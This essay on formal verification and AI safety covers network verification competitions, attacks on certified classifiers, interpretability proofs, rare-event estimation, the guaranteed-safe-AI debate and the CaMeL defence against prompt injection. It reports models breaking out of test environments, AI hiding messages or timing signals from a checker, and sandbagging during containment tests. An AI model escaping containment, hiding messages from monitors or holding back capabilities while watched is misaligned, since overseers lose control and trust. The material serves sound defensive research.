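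Other tools verify networks that weren't designed this way. They start with a range for each input and calculate the range of every later value. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2*a* − *b* is between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the tool has proved that the answer can't change. The ranges quickly become too wide because the calculation doesn't account for how the values depend on each other. The best tools therefore track some of these dependencies and, when a proof fails, split the problem into smaller cases.

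Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, came close, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of problems.

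| Networks | Parameters | Inputs the proof has to cover | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within fixed limits, described by 2–6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five readings about the aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | One image, with every value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
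| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The strongest properties have been proved for the smallest networks. The proofs about control systems cover everything the system could encounter within its limits, much as seL4's theorems do for kernel calls. Each proof about VGG16 covers changes to one photograph. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, since the tools did worse on transformers with 70,000 parameters than on a network 2,000 times as large. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, but the ones in these tests had only two or three layers.

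These tools' verdicts are not machine-checked proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported all 200 of the transformer problems as proved. Nobody refuted this, but the people who set the problems had removed images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, so its perfect score on the transformer problems is weak evidence. Ladner and colleagues say the competition's long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that a small, separate program could check.

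### How attackers beat certified networks

Attackers can fool a certified classifier even when its certificates are correct. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that people hardly notice but that are much larger than the certified radius, so the original image's certificate doesn't cover them. The attack also looks for an altered image whose wrong label is stable under small changes, so that the owner's software issues a strong certificate for that label.

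Ghiasi and colleagues call this certificate "spoofed", although it is valid, since nearby images do get the same wrong label. They warn owners not to treat a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them that no alteration inside the radius will work. An attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) used this information to find the smallest successful alteration 74% more often than comparable attacks did.

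Attackers can also exploit rounding errors. Many proofs about networks use real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterward gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for inputs where such errors mattered and found images that violated the robustness claims of a supposedly exact verifier. They also built networks that made another verifier give wrong results. A dishonest supplier, like the company in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan example, could use this second method to get an unsafe network approved.

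Rounding also complicated the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, and they use one fixed program to run the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different program might still give a different answer in very close cases.

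Both kinds of attack have counterparts in software. Rounding errors resemble Spectre because the machine does something that the proof's model of it leaves out. Engineers can fix this by including the rounding in the proof, as the competition tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. The Shadow Attack, like the command injection in Verdi, exploits a property that is narrower than what the owner wanted. This problem is harder to fix for images. A programmer can specify that a line break inside a key must not start a new command, but nobody has formally defined when two pictures look the same to a person. Researchers use a radius because they can calculate with it, but it excludes many changes that a person would consider harmless.

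### Language models

Distance is an even worse measure of similarity for text, since adding "not" to a sentence is a small change that can reverse its meaning. Proving a property for every possible prompt would avoid this problem, but there are too many prompts to try. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. To avoid this, the verifier must use the model's internal structure or limit the claim to prompts that follow a pattern it can analyse as a group.

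Recent proofs about real language models are much more limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds on attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens matter, in the first two layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The main experiments used five samples of text, and the bounds hold only in a small neighbourhood of each.

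Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to verify the tools people use to see what a model is representing. These tools replace part of a layer with a simpler network whose features have readable labels, such as one for dangerous pathogens. An auditor might block a request when that feature is active. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the replacement can differ from the original when someone swaps words for synonyms. Retraining one replacement for GPT-2 reduced that limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20.

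The replacement may not be the cause, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when a single word was swapped for a synonym. Ladner and Althoff analyse each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model, so their results don't guarantee anything about what GPT-2 will write.

### Proofs that use an explanation

When trying every input is impossible, an explanation of how a network works might make the proof shorter, as Dijkstra hoped for his multiplier. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers that each had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. With only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences, they could also run each model on all of them. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

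Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights, the method it has learned. These models had learned a simple method in which the order of the numbers hardly matters. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number smaller by one, so the largest receives most of the attention, and the model then copies whatever it attends to.

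A proof that runs the model on every sequence takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues shortened it by analysing the model's three internal pathways separately and considering only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They proved that these cases give a lower limit on accuracy over all sequences. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. An even shorter proof, which relies more heavily on the explanation of how the model works, takes about two million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

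The guaranteed figures fall because the explanation isn't complete. The parts of the network it leaves out look like random noise and have small effects in practice, but without a proof that these effects cancel out, the guarantee has to allow for the worst case. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 10 in either direction, but if nothing is known about the signs, the guarantee has to allow for 100. When errors pass through several parts of a network, the worst case can grow until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to proving guarantees for larger models.

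The models in the experiment have one layer with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, the other main component of a modern transformer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should yield a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee, and this may be their best use for now. Average accuracy is also the wrong property to prove against an attacker, since a guarantee of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 failing sequences.

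### Estimates between testing and proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from acting against people's interests, has tried to avoid the worst-case assumption. Its researchers want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that uses a network's weights to make a best guess about its behaviour. In the example of 100 errors, it would estimate a total near zero, give or take 10, until someone found a reason to expect the errors to have the same sign. Unlike a valid proof, such a guess can be wrong, but it can draw on facts about the network that tests of sample inputs would miss.

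The length field program shows why this might help. A million random tests would probably give an estimated failure rate of zero, but someone who reads the code can calculate the true rate without running the program. That rate isn't zero, so the owner also learns that a bad input exists.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a neural network *M* and a second network *C* that checks *M*'s output for catastrophic behaviour. *C* outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the catastrophe rate is the average of *C*(*M*(*x*)) over the inputs *x* that *M* is likely to receive. When catastrophes are too rare to appear in a sample, an estimator would have to infer the rate from the computations *M* and *C* perform.

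ARC's researchers have tried simpler versions of this on small language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the extremes that produce the token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token likely, then corrects for that selection. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. On one model, its best average error score was 2.2, compared with 3.8 for extrapolation and 6.5 for giving the same estimate every time.

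*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and so estimates their probability as zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate it. The paper's own method estimates the probability in stages. If one input in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

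This method needs intermediate levels that lead toward the failure. A backdoor that opens only for a valid digital signature would have none, because an almost correct signature works no better than a random one. Importance sampling would also fail, since it has to find an input that opens the backdoor. An estimator that used the weights might do better, but Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem shows that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors even from people who can read every weight.

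Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on beating random sampling, an aim it explains in *Competing with sampling*. Its researchers conjecture that a procedure using a network's structure can estimate anything that sampling can, at least as accurately for the same effort. In May 2026 they reported success for one kind of network, wide multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers without attention. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes a method that estimates the average output of such a network more accurately than sampling does, without running the network.

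These networks have random weights and have not yet been trained to do anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, which the researchers expect to be much harder.

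## Whether AI safety needs guarantees

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large language model will write or do. Some researchers conclude that a powerful model should act on the world only through ordinary software that people can prove correct. Others reply that such proofs would leave out most of what makes AI dangerous.

### The case for guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They say proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.

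Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, powerful hardware would run a program only if the program carried a proof that it met its specification. AI could write the program and the proof but not the checker, which can be very small. One checker for the MetaMath proof system is 300 lines of Python. Similar hardware would control drones, DNA synthesisers and data centres, so a terrorist who asked an AGI to design and spread a virus would face hardware checks at every stage. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Neural networks would discover useful methods, which AI tools would convert into ordinary code.

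They support the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a malicious AGI may find that sequence.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because a safe system may have only proofs that are too long for anyone to find, such as one that checks every multiplication on Dijkstra's machine. Failing to find a proof is therefore no sign that a system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro's better argument is that people without a proof have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

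The following year both men joined 15 others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a more flexible proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They want the developer of any sufficiently dangerous system to provide a quantitative guarantee of its safety, and they doubt that testing can supply one. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

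Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof against attackers, because attackers search for weak points, while a bridge only has to withstand loads such as wind and traffic.

### World model, specification and verifier

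Their scheme has three components: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. For an AI that controls a power grid, the specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The world model describes how generators, power lines and customers respond to the AI's commands. The verifier then shows that the commands meet the specification if the world model is accurate. Nobody has to understand the AI itself, because the guarantee concerns its outputs and their effects.

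Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
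| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated fuzzing | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier near the top of its scale, which at least calculates how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. They don't require certainty. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least

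(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in 1,000, a guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with a probability of only 37%. To keep that probability at 99%, ε must be about one in 100,000.

Someone has to estimate ε, probably from observations, and an attacker can invalidate the estimate by creating a rare combination of loads that the grid model gets wrong.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to formalise. It requires a detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases.

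A developer could use something measurable as a substitute for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this can fail under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An AI that plans well may find actions that satisfy the measure and still hurt people. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because most kinds of data fit several sets of preferences, no matter how much data the developer collects.

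Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification can name the conditions a system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, and err on the side of caution, without capturing everything people value. Ammann considers the approach promising for power grids, supply chains and some research processes, but not for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain. This is a large concession, since people use today's most capable models mainly through language.

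Whether a safety guarantee is feasible depends heavily on the choice of specification, as the example of DNA synthesis shows. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that software for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing tool Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does.

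Omohundro answered, in the discussion below Ammann's reply, that the proposal was much narrower. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Hatfield-Dodds's reading fits the 2023 wording, but the narrower version is far more practical because the board makes the biological judgement and the proof only has to show that the machine makes nothing off the list.

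Ammann suggests a test that would cover new sequences too. A computer would model each protein a virus can make, and the virus would pass if none of them could help it enter a human cell. Ammann accepts that such a test would reject some useful gene therapies. It would also miss harms that don't depend on a virus entering a cell, so a gene for a toxin might pass.

### Whether a world model can support a proof

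Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the physical world doesn't come with a complete set of rules. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but none that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail. A proof about a physical outcome would also need accurate data about the starting conditions.

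The objection predates the scheme. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. That seems unlikely to matter for a power grid, and Dickson's doubts about biology and human behaviour are more serious.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks Dalrymple and colleagues have moved the difficulty instead of solving it, because they still have to convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

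Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. It has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true, but it can leave much unspecified. For example, a model can put a 50-degree upper limit on a temperature without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, it can allow for every action a person might take without predicting which one they will choose.

Ammann also wants a simple backup controller and a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. In one such design, an advanced AI controls a plant while a verifier checks a couple of steps ahead. If the AI's next moves would put the plant in a state from which the backup couldn't return it to safety, the backup takes over at once. The verifier therefore needs reliable predictions for only a few steps, not for months.

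This addresses the objection that nobody can simulate the world in detail. It is less effective against the objection that a model may be wrong, since someone still has to know that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. More cautious estimates would not have helped the researchers who proved the WPA2 handshake secure, because their model left out key installation.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware", asked for a demonstration, and said that monitoring would be pointless if a guarantee really existed. The last point goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is more useful if someone monitors whether those assumptions hold. Another participant thought the charge of vaporware was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old.

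NIST (2026) has since announced a proof that applies Gödel's kind of logic to AI, and says the proof supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. Ammann's scheme already includes monitoring, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a guarantee adds to it.

### What a stronger adversary changes

Omohundro thinks the critics have the argument backwards. He says formal verification doesn't make safety easy, but a complex system without a proof is probably unsafe, and increasingly powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses. Elsewhere, he proposes modeling systems formally and designing them so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably can't break the safety rules. For AI itself, this means a gatekeeper that checks proofs. The AI may compute anything, but it must submit each solution with a proof that the solution is safe, and the gatekeeper releases a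 solution only after checking its proof.

The bugs that AI models found in Firefox support Omohundro's premise. Stronger attackers make proofs more valuable, but they also make mistakes in a proof's assumptions more dangerous, because they search harder for attacks outside the specified class. A capable AI could start with the specifications and unproved code, where most faults in verified software have been found.

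A clever AI might also hide something, such as a message to another AI, in a solution that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it controls at most one bit of information each time. Over 20 questions, that allows about a million possible messages, far fewer than a page of free text allows. If several solutions are acceptable, the limit per question rises with the number of choices.

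One commenter noticed that the AI could also signal by answering some questions faster than others. The programs that communicated through seL4's cache did much the same. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work has a single provably correct answer. The share is probably small, because few business letters or building designs have only one acceptable version.

Hatfield-Dodds raises a different problem for any scheme that confines AI to answering questions. Someone can turn such an AI into an agent with a short loop of code that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer. Omohundro replies that the surrounding infrastructure has to withstand such agents, whoever builds them.

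### Whether the boundary can stay small

A third group of researchers would leave both the model and the physical world out of the proof. They assume an attacker may already control the model, as the HACMS engineers did with the helicopter's camera software, and try to secure the ordinary software around it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to send the document elsewhere. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

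1. One model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name of the document, and sends the document.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts these details. It can't send email or use any other tool.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it.
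4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules. One rule might be that a document may go only to people who already have permission to read it.

The attacker's text can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without access to that text. The text can still cause the second model to return the wrong address. The fourth step is meant to catch this by blocking the email or asking the user to confirm it.

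The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of their paper reported 67%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive.

Unlike most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, CaMeL limits the damage even when an attack fools the model. But the guarantee depends on the design and the rules, and a mistake in the interpreter could undo it. Someone has to write a rule for every tool, and users who see too many confirmation requests may approve them all. CaMeL also can't stop a malicious document from making a summary false, and it works poorly when the user wants the assistant to follow whatever instructions an email contains.

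Later in 2025, Microsoft researchers proposed a related system, FIDES, which also labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and blocks actions that would break its rules. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The agent plans every branch of its task before it sees anything an attacker could have written. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading agents. This loss is much greater than on AgentDojo, probably because computer use depends heavily on reacting to what appears on the screen. Attackers could also still alter the screen to push the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

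Other projects aim to secure the machines that models run on. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends purpose-built data centres with as few features as possible and formal methods for the most critical components. RAND says operators could build these centres with proven technology, but fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to prove, with help from AI, that about 1,200 lines of Linux code follow their specification and are memory-safe. The code sets up connections for WireGuard, a program that encrypts network traffic. Galois promises that if the proof fails, it will provide a record of where the tools fell short.

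Smith reported AI-written proofs about 123 libraries, and these proofs make such projects more realistic than they were in 2023. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving called for ambitious software verification, drawing on a survey of formal methods researchers.

The British government's research funding agency ARIA has moved in the same direction. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up, originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that the agency had cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire most of the skills needed anyway. Ammann, who was running the programme by May 2026, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less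 likely", and that the programme has moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Its first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA changed course because AI improved faster than it had expected, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work. It does bring the programme closer to work its critics already supported. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider this a substitute for AI safety work. Another participant in the discussion replied that the two are inseparable, because a company can't control what its model does after someone steals it.

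Proofs about the software around a model are most useful when the model needs few permissions. An assistant that only sorts a user's email can do little harm if the boundary around it is proved to hold. If a company lets an agent write to customers, change the company's code and pay invoices, the boundary is much less useful because it permits the most damaging actions.

### What developers rely on

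OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) shows how a leading developer argues that its models are safe. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

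OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, supported by evidence. It reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases and accept evidence from tests, theory or both. The main difference is that they want a numerical estimate of the risk and a sound argument that the true risk is no higher.

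The containment tests are penetration tests with an AI as the attacker. They are better evidence than most penetration tests because OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment in July, which shows that the attackers are capable. But a model that wanted to escape might not use its best method while its developer was watching, and the tests provide little evidence about attackers with methods that the company's own models lack.

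Someone or something also has to notice the problem before anyone can order a halt. An agent can send a confidential file in less than 35 seconds, so the halting system limits the damage from a failure but can't always prevent the first harmful act.

### Whether one failure is tolerable

Tegmark and Omohundro would accept great expense and inconvenience for a proof because they are thinking of human extinction. Dalrymple and colleagues would let society decide how often it will accept harm of a given size. Ammann points out that a guarantee may be a limit, such as a chance of at most 1% that something overheats. Hatfield-Dodds wants a variety of methods and fears that people will expect too much from formal verification.

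Combining several safeguards can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in a thousand would together miss one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues use this calculation themselves. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one researcher compared guaranteed safe AI to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each layer covers holes in the others, and added that "guaranteed" is then a misleading name.

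Attackers make it hard to assume that two layers of defense will fail independently. A prompt that deceives one model often works on another, and an intruder can keep trying until an attempt gets past both layers. If the first successful attack does only minor damage, the developer can study it and repair both layers, but repairs can't undo the theft of model weights.
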